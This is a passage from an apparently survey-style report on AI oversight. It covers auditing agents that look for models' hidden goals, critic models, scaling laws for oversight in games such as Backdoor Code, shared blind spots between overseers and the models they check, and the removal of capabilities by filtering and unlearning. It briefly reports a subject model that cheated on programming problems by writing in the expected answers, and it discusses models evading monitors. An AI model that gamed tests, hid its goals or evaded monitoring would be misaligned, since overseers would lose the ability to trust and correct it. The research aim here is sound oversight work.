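The investigator often failed to use good evidence. One subject cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool pointed to features about the inputs and outputs of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. They call the wider problem the tool-to-agent gap, and suggest that it may narrow as agents become more capable. If so, general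 capability matters a lot even when a specialist supplies the evidence.

Special training might close the gap as well. None of the setups in AuditBench used an investigator trained for auditing, so the benchmark compares tools rather than comparing specialist investigators with general ones. More searching can also make up for some lack of skill. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier test by Anthropic in which a general investigator found a model's hidden goal 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

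### Where specialists have an advantage

The specialists did best on tasks that general models have had little practice with and where a program can compute the right answer. General models rarely see activations in training and hardly ever have to guess a prompt from a reply. The specialists' answers can be checked against a neuron's real activity, the next words of a text or a planted secret, as Steinhardt's argument requires.

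The advantage shrinks on more familiar tasks. Karvonen and colleagues found that an activation oracle could detect when a model was making up facts, but simple prompting also worked well. An agent's transcript is familiar text too, and nobody can compute whether a strange decision in it was sabotage or an honest mistake. The neuron explainer's success is weak evidence that a small specialist could tell the difference.

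The evidence about general capability is even weaker. All the trained specialists began as general language models, and none of the main results includes tests of mathematics, coding or agentic work before and after the training. The results therefore can't support "no gain", although there is no particular reason to expect that training a model to describe neurons would make it much better at mathematics. The evidence for "below danger" is better, at least for the specialists built from models with eight billion parameters or fewer, because these are far less capable than today's frontier systems.

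## Does the ability to find errors follow general ability?

Among models with no special training as critics, the more capable ones are usually better at finding errors in reasoning, but the correlation is loose. Training on a few thousand examples can make a small model as good at finding errors as one ten times its size. The leading models of mid-2026 did little better than guessing when they judged safety research proposals.

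### Finding the first wrong step

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, gave critics maths problems with step-by-step solutions. The critic had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. They scored critics by F1, which here combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × A × B / (A + B)

A is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the critic identifies the faulty step, B is the percentage of sound solutions that it passes, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A critic that passes everything has an A of 0 and a B of 100, so its F1 is 0. A critic with an A of 30 and a B of 90 has an F1 of 45, compared with an arithmetic mean of 60. A critic that is always lenient or always harsh therefore gets a low F1.

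The table gives average scores on six sets of problems.

| Critic | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion (a reasoning model) | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, after 4,500 example critiques | 54.1 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning with automatic labels | 63.5 |
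| The same, after reinforcement learning with human labels | 67.1 |

Larger models are much better at finding errors, and so are models skilled at long reasoning, but specialising in mathematics doesn't help. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math scored only 20.0, and the 72-billion-parameter version also did worse than its general counterpart. This fits the earlier finding that training a model only to solve problems often doesn't make it better at judging solutions.

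The example critiques came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. It criticised each step, then either checked the step by a different method or criticised its own critique, and merged the two into one critique. Yang and colleagues kept a critique only if its verdicts on all the steps matched human labels. The small model that imitated these critiques performed roughly as well as the larger model.

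Reinforcement learning then made the student model outperform its teacher, without any labels from a stronger model. To label steps automatically, Yang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model continue the solution many times from each step. They marked a step as the first error if every continuation from it and from later steps failed, while more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded. Training on about 14,200 problems labelled this way raised the student's F1 from 54.1 to 63.5.

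A small model can therefore learn to find errors better than a much larger one from the same family. But the reasoning model of the same size did just as well (63.4) with no training as a critic, so general training in reasoning can produce the same skill. The F1 scores don't show whether the trained critic became better at solving problems.

A critic can also get credit for a bad argument. In Yang and colleagues' main example, the problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even numbers. The solution calls the first number x and the square y², and states that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be multiples of 4. The untrained model accepts this step. The trained critic rejects it on the grounds that y only has to be even, and Yang and colleagues present this as a success. But the critic's argument leaves out the fact that x is even, which makes the statement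 true. For example, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, so y is 6, y − 2 is 4 and y + 2 is 8. The critic's objection is therefore wrong, although a strict marker could still object that the solution skipped the proof.

### Critics weaker than the model they check

An overseer weaker than its subject needs to find errors that the subject couldn't avoid. Two experiments each tested a 7-billion-parameter critic on a solver of its own size and on one with 72 billion parameters. The solver answered a maths problem, read the critique and could then revise its answer. One experiment used the critic from *DeepCritic*. The other, from *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used a critic trained without critiques from a stronger model. Training rewarded this critic first for correct verdicts, and then also for critiques that led to a correct second attempt.

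| Critic | Solver | Correct before critique | Correct after | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 7 billion | 74.0% | 77.2% | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues | 72 billion | 77.0% | 82.0% | 22% |
| Xi and colleagues | 7 billion | 45.7% | 58.4% | 23% |
| Xi and colleagues | 72 billion | 79.1% | 80.3% | 6% |

The experiments disagree about whether a critic helps less as the solver gets stronger. A stronger solver makes fewer and subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch, but it can also do more with a hint. Yang and colleagues' critic had learned from a 72-billion-parameter model, so it may have been less outmatched than its size suggests. (The third row also uses a larger set of problems than the others, and a solver without the usual instruction training.)

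Xi and colleagues' critic judged 89% of the large solver's answers correctly on the maths test. Passing every answer would have scored 79%, so the critic had some skill. On TheoremQA, a harder test that also covers physics and finance, it judged only 47% correctly. The solver got 79% of those problems wrong, so rejecting every answer would have scored 79%. These figures imply that the critic passed at least 40% of the wrong answers. This is a serious weakness because an overseer is most useful on problems that the model it oversees finds hard.

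Accurate verdicts may not help a solver correct its answers. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on critiques from a stronger model. Its accuracy in judging answers to the 2025 AIME rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but when the solver revised its work using the critiques, the solver's score rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Tang and colleagues report that the critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and that its suggestions were vague or merely restated the problem. Even 80.6% may not be a good result. If the test kept the solver's natural mix of answers, about 86% of them were wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been more accurate.

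Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the critic for correct verdicts and later also for critiques that led the solver to the right answer. This raised the solver's score after revision to 21.2%. The same amount of training on verdicts alone raised it to 19.6%, so the reward for useful critiques accounts for only a small part of the gain. The critiques also grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. The critic may have been working through the problems itself, which would make its skill at finding errors hard to separate from its skill at solving.

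Critic training transferred somewhat to other material. A second critic, built from a reasoning model and trained only on mathematics, raised its solver's score on programming problems from 51.0% to 54.1%, compared with 52.4% when the untrained model was the critic. The same critic slightly helped QwQ, a stronger reasoning model. QwQ wrote 32 answers to each AIME problem, and the critic removed those it judged wrong. The most common remaining answer was right 1.5 percentage points more often than in an ordinary majority vote, a gain of less than half a problem on a 30-problem test.

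*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports that a weaker critic failed. Wang wanted a writer model to produce reasoning in the style of the Qwen family, and trained a critic to tell the imitations from real Qwen reasoning. A critic smaller than the writer learned shortcuts within a few hundred training steps. It scored well on new pairs but gave the writer nothing to learn from, so Wang made the critic at least as large as the writer. Wang mentions this only briefly and gives no figures, and the critic judged whether reasoning was genuine, not whether it was correct. Still, the failure matters for oversight because the usual test on examples held back from training didn't reveal it.

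### How success depends on the gap

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how an overseer's chance of success falls as its subject pulls ahead. They treat oversight as a game between the two and give each player an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If the subject's score in the game is S and the overseer's is O, the standard Elo formula gives the overseer's chance of success as

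1 / (1 + 10^((S − O) / 400))

Equal scores give 50%, and a 400-point deficit gives 9%.

A player's score in the game depends on its general ability, which has its own Elo score. Very weak models can't play the game at all, so small improvements in general ability don't raise their scores. Above some level, the game score rises linearly with general ability, then eventually levels off. The slope determines how much a gap in general ability affects the game. If 100 points of general ability add only 25 points in the game, an overseer 400 points behind in general ability trails by 100 in the game and succeeds 36% of the time.

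Engels and colleagues fitted such curves to four games. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they calculate these success rates:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding secret enemies among the players) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger subjects. They are also based on the assumption of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, and the stronger model then becomes the trusted model for the next step.

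Dividing the gap between an overseer and its subject into smaller steps makes each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer a head start worth 400 points, and scores otherwise rise one for one with general ability. Crossing a 400-point gap in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. Adding a model halfway between creates two steps, each of which succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Without the head start, dividing the gap lowers the overall chance of success, because even an overseer as able as its subject would fail half the time.

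These results are discouraging for the prospect of overseeing a much stronger model with a weaker general one. But the framework treats skill in the game as depending only on general ability, so it doesn't show what a specialised overseer could do. In the framework's terms, *DeepCritic* gave a small model more skill at the same level of general ability. We don't know how much similar training would improve an overseer that looks for backdoors, but the low success rate on Backdoor Code suggests that it would need to improve a great deal.

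### When a more capable checker helps less

Most measures of error-finding count how often a checker is right, and this can be a poor guide to how useful it is. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a measure called verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

A verifier's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct. If a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, the solver's accuracy should approach the verifier's precision. The most the verifier can add is therefore its precision minus the solver's accuracy without it.

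Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 problems right. One verifier accepts every answer. Its verdicts are right 80% of the time, and its precision is also 80%, so its gain is zero. A second verifier accepts 56 of the 80 right answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Its verdicts are right only 72% of the time, but 56 of the 60 answers it accepts are correct, so its precision is 93% and its gain is 13 points.

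Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine kinds of problem. The models that were better at solving problems also judged answers more accurately overall, but they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own or came from a model in the same family. They therefore gained little from checking their own work, and were most useful for checking answers from other model families.

Strong models often check their work before they finish. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. When errors remain in a strong model's answer, the model has often missed them in one check already, so a second check by the same model is unlikely to catch them.

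The other reason is that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose answers were similar to their own, even when the two models came from different families. This problem could get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It measures how much two models' mistakes overlap and corrects for the overlap expected by chance, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. It also finds that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

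More errors could get through as both the overseer and the model it checks improve, if the two increasingly make the same mistakes. Suppose an overseer misses exactly the errors it would have made itself. If an older model gets 200 of 1,000 problems wrong and its overseer would make 30% of those errors, the overseer misses 60. If a newer model gets only 100 wrong but a newer overseer would make 70% of those errors, that overseer misses 70.

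Shared blind spots can also affect an overseer that reads a model's internals. Activation oracles tended to miss a quirk that they shared with their subject, and MINT Research reports the same pattern in 20 models with secret words. An overseer from a different model family should help, but less so if all families are converging on the same mistakes.

Lu and colleagues also found that tasks that are easy to solve tend to be easy to check. Verifiers helped most in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where they can test an answer against the rules. They helped less with factual questions, because someone who doesn't know the answer usually can't recognise it either. This supports Christiano's argument that an overseer needs to know what its subject knows, at least where the work depends on facts.

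### Judging safety research

Much of what an overseer might have to judge has no answer key. If AI systems carry out safety research, for example, somebody has to decide which of their proposals are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this. One of the proposals is to study whether a model can more easily evade a monitoring system if it can observe the system's side effects, such as delays.

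Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers worked alone at first, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. A model succeeds if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%.

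Some of the models' failures may reflect poor elicitation rather than a lack of judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points, or about three pairs. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

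Fable 5's score of 60% on 92 pairs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 50% to 70%. The uncertainty is larger still because the pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had preferences unrelated to the researchers' and to each other's, the chance that at least one would reach 60% by luck is between a third and a half. The human estimate, based on 85 pairs, could also be off by about nine points in either direction. There is fairly good evidence that researchers agree with each other more than models agree with them, but only weak evidence that Fable 5 has any of this skill.

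The labels are a bigger problem. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion and strong confidence raised this to 68%, and requiring a gap of two points raised it further. This makes the labels more consistent but doesn't show that they are right, because nobody carried out the research to see which proposals succeeded. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

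The choice of proposals may also have put the models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 graded its own drafts over several rounds and kept the best, so the surviving proposals had already met a model's standard of quality. The remaining differences between them were probably the ones models are worst at detecting. The models might well find a test that included the discarded drafts easier.

The models that Baig and colleagues tested came out over about ten months, and apart from Fable 5, the later ones did not score clearly better than the earlier ones. The test is too small to rule out slow improvement, but a developer who relies on general progress for this kind of oversight could wait a long time.

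Asking several models to vote may not help. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used 19 machine-learning papers to build 80 choices between possible next steps. The models often chose differently from the original researchers, and often in the same way, for example by favouring scaling up a result or showing that it generalises. The researchers' choices aren't necessarily better, but voting can't correct a preference that the models share.

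Larger tests would settle some of this. *SoundnessBench*, by Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with peer reviewers' ratings of their soundness. A score on a test that size has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 5 points on *TASTE*. However, the ratings are reviewers' opinions, and soundness is only part of what makes a proposal worth pursuing.

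Training a specialist in this kind of judgement would be much harder than training a maths critic, because no program can check the verdicts. Based on the schedule Baig and colleagues describe, the researchers spent about 90 hours rating and discussing proposals to get 92 usable pairs. Yang and colleagues' automatic method labelled 14,200 maths problems without human judges.

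## Can broad skills be kept out of an overseer or removed from it?

Most overseers today begin as general language models, so they have broad skills before anyone trains them for oversight. A developer who wants an overseer to stay "below danger" could instead train a narrow model from scratch, or take a general model and remove what the overseer doesn't need. Researchers have had some success with both approaches, but they have mostly kept out or removed knowledge of particular subjects. None of their experiments removed a skill as broad as planning.

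### Learning a narrow skill from scratch

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies when a network can learn a narrow skill without broad training. It uses parity tasks, in which the network decides whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Suppose the network reads the bits 1 0 1 1 0 1. One simple task covers the first, third and fourth bits, which are all ones, so the answer is "odd". Another covers the remaining three bits, which include a single one, so the answer is again "odd". A combined task covers all six bits. A network that has learned both simple tasks can use their answers to work out that the total is even, because two odd numbers add up to an even number.

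The network has to learn from examples which bits matter. In the experiment, each of four simple tasks depended on four bits out of 64, and the combined task depended on all 16 of those bits. Extra bits specified which task to do. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the combined task, typically within 200 million examples, even though only a fifth of their examples were of that task. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

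The likely reason is that the simple skills are steps towards the complex one. On a parity task, a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has solved the simple tasks only has to combine four answers. Networks with two layers of hidden neurons, which can find the simple answers in the first layer and combine them in the second, learned faster than networks with one. But 19 of 40 single-layer networks also learned the combination, so this can't be the whole explanation.

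If finding flaws resembles the combined task, training an overseer only on flaws would probably fail. Teaching it to program and reason first might work, but would produce a much broader model. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that real tasks may not show such strong effects. They note that self-driving cars don't need training on broad text data. Training for most real skills can also reward partial success. An overseer that catches half of the common bugs is already useful, and further training can improve it.

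Narrow training from scratch has worked for a simple kind of detection. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained classifiers to pick out medical words in web pages. They built one on two small models, with 122 million parameters in total, that they had trained on equal amounts of medical papers and educational web pages. It scored 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that balances missed words against false alarms, while a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, a general model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.81. However, the training labels came from much larger general models, and recognising medical words is far easier than recognising sabotage.

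### Cutting down a general model

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network, such as individual neurons. If each skill had its own neurons, a developer could keep the ones for finding flaws and delete the rest.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks, trying to keep one family's combined task and delete the other's. They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the network's error on the task they were keeping, then deleted the lowest-scoring neurons and briefly retrained the network on that task. In many networks the two tasks shared neurons. Even after as much pruning as the task they were keeping allowed, a little training could often bring back some of the other. The amount of sharing depended heavily on the random seed.

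Further training with a group-sparsity penalty helped. It minimises

error on the kept task + λ × (sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the sum. If those weights belonged to two different neurons, they would add 3 + 4 = 7. Training therefore gathers the useful weights into a few neurons and shrinks the others towards zero. After this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the first task, and they could not recover the second at any level of pruning.

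They then turned to language models, with predicting Python code as the narrow skill. They compared three ways of making a small Python model:

- pruning Llama-3.2-1B and retraining what was left on Python;
- training a new model on Python from scratch;
- distillation, in which a new model learns to match the predictions of a larger one, here Llama-3.1-8B.

For a given size and level of performance, pruning needed much less data than the other two methods. One run deleted half of the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the pruned model predicted Python code as well as the original, with a loss of about 1.3. On a smaller problem, recognising even-numbered handwritten digits, only pruning could reliably reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The comparison doesn't count the data used to train the general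 model, so it applies to developers who already have one.

Deleting parts of Llama at random worked almost as well as choosing them carefully. At the same step, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301. The model evidently has no compact set of "Python neurons" to keep. Michaud and colleagues didn't test what the pruned models could do apart from Python, so their results show that a smaller model can retain a narrow skill with little compute, but not that it loses its other skills.

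They suggest two explanations for the breadth of today's models. If a general model is a collection of separate task-specific circuits, developers should be able to transfer the ones they need to a specialist model. If a single algorithm underlies all its skills, an equally strong narrow model could be difficult to build. These possibilities resemble Epoch AI's "contingent" and "deep" worlds, and pruning experiments haven't yet shown which is closer to the truth.

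### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Keeping knowledge out of a model from the start is more reliable than removing it later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology, which can help people make either medicines or weapons, out of the training data. The resulting models kept their general capabilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge.

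Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but were not noticeably worse at subjects unrelated to medicine and biology.

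They nevertheless call filtering a blunt instrument. Their classifier looks for text containing medical knowledge, but the aim is to remove any text that improves medical ability. These two categories overlap enough in medicine for the method to work. They would probably overlap very little for planning, which has no vocabulary of its own. Recipes, chess commentaries and accounts of bank robberies can all teach a model something about ordering steps towards a goal, and a filter that removed all such text would leave little to train on.

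Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The evidence they review suggests that filtering is effective for entire fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity or for some niche topics. They leave open whether it can separate skills as closely connected as attacking and defending computers. This matters for oversight because a reviewer looking for security flaws uses much of the same knowledge as an attacker.

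### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering requires a separate training run for every combination of subjects a developer might want to leave out. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the alternative of controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. The developer can then delete a part along with what it has learned.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied a version of this to a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parts. For some of the other articles, they trained the model with those parts switched off. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero and measured how much biology text it took to restore the lost knowledge.

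| Method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related sciences | 92 million |
| Confining biology and deleting it | 92 million |

Confinement also works well when some labels are missing. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the parts of the model reserved for Spanish, it was about as good at Spanish as a model trained on less than a million tokens of it. Once the reserved parts had begun to specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those parts. This is encouraging for broader skills, because nobody could label every passage that teaches planning. But Spanish is easy to tell apart from English, and planning may not separate from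 other skills in the same way.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built models of up to 5 billion parameters with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The output of each such layer is

output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. One training run gave close approximations to five separately filtered models. Removal is far from total, however. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, a model with modules switched off still predicted text on the missing subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtering did worse, at 85%.

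The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned from ordinary program code. Switching off the module should therefore remove specialist knowledge and leave most of the ability to read a program, which is roughly what a developer would want in a code reviewer. But Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and an overseer would need a lot of that training.

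### Unlearning a skill after training

Unlearning is an attempt to remove something a model already knows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a demanding standard for success: restoring the capability should be about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it.

Many methods that appear to remove skills don't meet this standard. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) reduced performance in mathematics or Python by more than 80%, usually while losing less than 10% elsewhere. Their best method detects activations typical of the unwanted skill and replaces the answer with "Your query is not valid." The skill is still in the weights, and anyone who has them can turn off the detector. *Reveal and Release* (2025) reduced a model's score on a Python test to zero while preserving its school mathematics. This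 was impressively selective, but a zero score doesn't show how much training would restore the skill.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's weights can retain traces of a skill that no longer appears in its behaviour. They took a model that could multiply and divide and trained it to match the outputs of a model that had never learned to. The outputs then matched almost perfectly, but the first model relearned multiplication and division much faster than the second learned them.

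Their remedy was to train a new, randomly initialised model to imitate the unlearned one. The new model could still add and subtract, and in the best cases it relearned multiplication and division almost as slowly as a model that had never seen them. A cheaper version partly scrambles the unlearned model before retraining it:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α makes relearning harder but requires more retraining, and β sets the scale of the noise. At its strongest, the method was as robust as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing power. It worked less cleanly when used to remove weapons-related knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a general model, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88%.

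The arithmetic result is the strongest evidence here that developers can remove a skill and not just a body of facts, since multiplication is a procedure that applies to new numbers. But multiplication is a narrow skill, and it builds on addition, so Lee and colleagues removed the more advanced skill and kept the basic one. If recognising a harmful plan builds on the ability to plan, an overseer might need the basic skill removed and the advanced one kept, like a pupil who forgets addition but can still do long multiplication.

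When researchers have removed material from models, broad skills have mostly either survived or been damaged by accident. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited out the parts of a model's weights most associated with memorised text. The model got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but its logical reasoning survived. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that standard methods for removing hazardous knowledge badly damaged reasoning, and one of them reduced accuracy to zero on three tests of mathematics and science. A model in that state would be safer but useless as an overseer.

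*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that dangerous capabilities can emerge from combinations of harmless knowledge, in which case there is no dangerous part to delete. Planning is probably one of these capabilities.

### What an overseer could lose

None of these experiments removed skills from an overseer, so what follows is inference. An overseer that reviews agents' transcripts plausibly relies on reading code, following arguments and working out what an honest agent would have done. These skills make up a large part of general capability, and removing them would probably ruin the overseer. It could much more easily do without knowledge of subjects it never has to judge, such as virology if it oversees a coding agent.

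If the subject model does work on virology, removing that knowledge from the overseer recreates Christiano's informed oversight problem. Rathi and Radford tested whether the internals of their filtered models contained enough information to sort text by topic. The models could distinguish medical from non-medical text nearly as well as unfiltered models could, but they struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A filtered overseer might therefore detect that an agent had strayed into virology without being able to tell a vaccine protocol from a dangerous one. That would be enough to oversee an agent that shouldn't be doing virology at all, but not one assigned to design vaccines.

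People could supply the missing facts when an audit required them. The models that Merullo and colleagues edited could still answer questions when the relevant facts were in their input. A thief could also supply the facts to a stolen overseer, so removing them protects best against people who don't have them.

Some removals that make sense for other models would harm an overseer. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out material about how developers test and monitor AI systems, to make it harder for a model to scheme. An overseer would need that material to recognise when the model it oversees is evading a test.

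Agentic ability may be the best broad skill to leave out, because developers can add much of it after pretraining by training models on long tasks. They could build the overseer from a version of the model that hasn't had this training. This would work better for an overseer that reads transcripts and reports to people than for one that runs its own experiments. Someone who obtained the weights could still do the missing training, so the developers would need to measure how much training it takes to add the ability.

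The modular method could test this directly. A developer could train a model with a removable module that learns from records of agents completing long tasks, then train the model to find flaws and test both skills with the module on and off. If turning the module off sharply reduced the model's agentic ability, and fine-tuning was slow to restore it, while flaw-finding hardly changed, the two skills would be largely separable. If both skills fell sharply, that would support the critics' view that an overseer needs some of the same abilities as the agents it watches.

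## Software flaw-finding as a test case

Computer security is a good place to test whether flaw-finding can grow without other skills, because the closest dangerous skill, exploiting the flaws, is easy to name and measure. Code reviewers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working way of using one. Developing an exploit is closer to agentic ability, since it usually takes several steps that all have to work. A model that was excellent at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them would be an encouraging example for overseers in general.

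Security is also an easier case than most kinds of oversight, because many vulnerabilities can be confirmed automatically. When a flaw makes a program misuse its memory, a standard tool can detect the misuse as the program runs, but nobody has a comparable tool for confirming that a model has a hidden aim. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real.

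### Where developers think the skill came from

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. To test it, Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be and ran the program to check. Another copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. The flaws it found included one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

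Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find software flaws. They say the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. This is good evidence that general progress can produce flaw-finding skill and tends to bring attacking skill too. It is much weaker evidence against Steinhardt's claim that specialized training can produce oversight skill without general progress, because Anthropic didn't try that.

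The model may also have had a good deal of unplanned practice at security. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot found that security material and vulnerability-research tasks had ended up in its training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The same could easily happen at any company that trains models on large amounts of code.

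OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to identify vulnerabilities, SecurityBrief Asia reports. According to the blog stephenvantran (2026), the score on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden text, rose from 67.4% to 77.6% compared with earlier results. Scores on two coding tests also rose, from 56.4% to 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 76.0% to 81.4% on SWE-Lancer. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro is what one would expect if the training mainly improved security skill, but the gain on SWE-Lancer is harder to explain that way, and the models may differ in many other ways. The security gain is also partly a gain in attacking, because capture-the-flag challenges require the model to exploit the flaws it finds. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity, without definitive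 evidence that it had reached that level.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Mythos improved on Opus 4.6 much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The first three rows of the table come from Carlini and colleagues, and the last comes from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Less serious crashes caused in about 1,000 open-source projects | About 250–275 | 595 |
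| Complete takeovers in the same test | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, over several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Known flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

The number of crashes a little more than doubled, while the number of working exploits rose at least tenfold. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences. Cheng and colleagues also report results on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Every model could trigger the flaws it was given. Mythos gained full control of the program with 21 of them. Only one other model gained full control with any, and it did so with two, using its developer's own software.

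Evidence from outside Anthropic looks similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

No public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to be informative, so Epoch AI looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations. That number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and an older model would have found more flaws too if people had run it that much more often.

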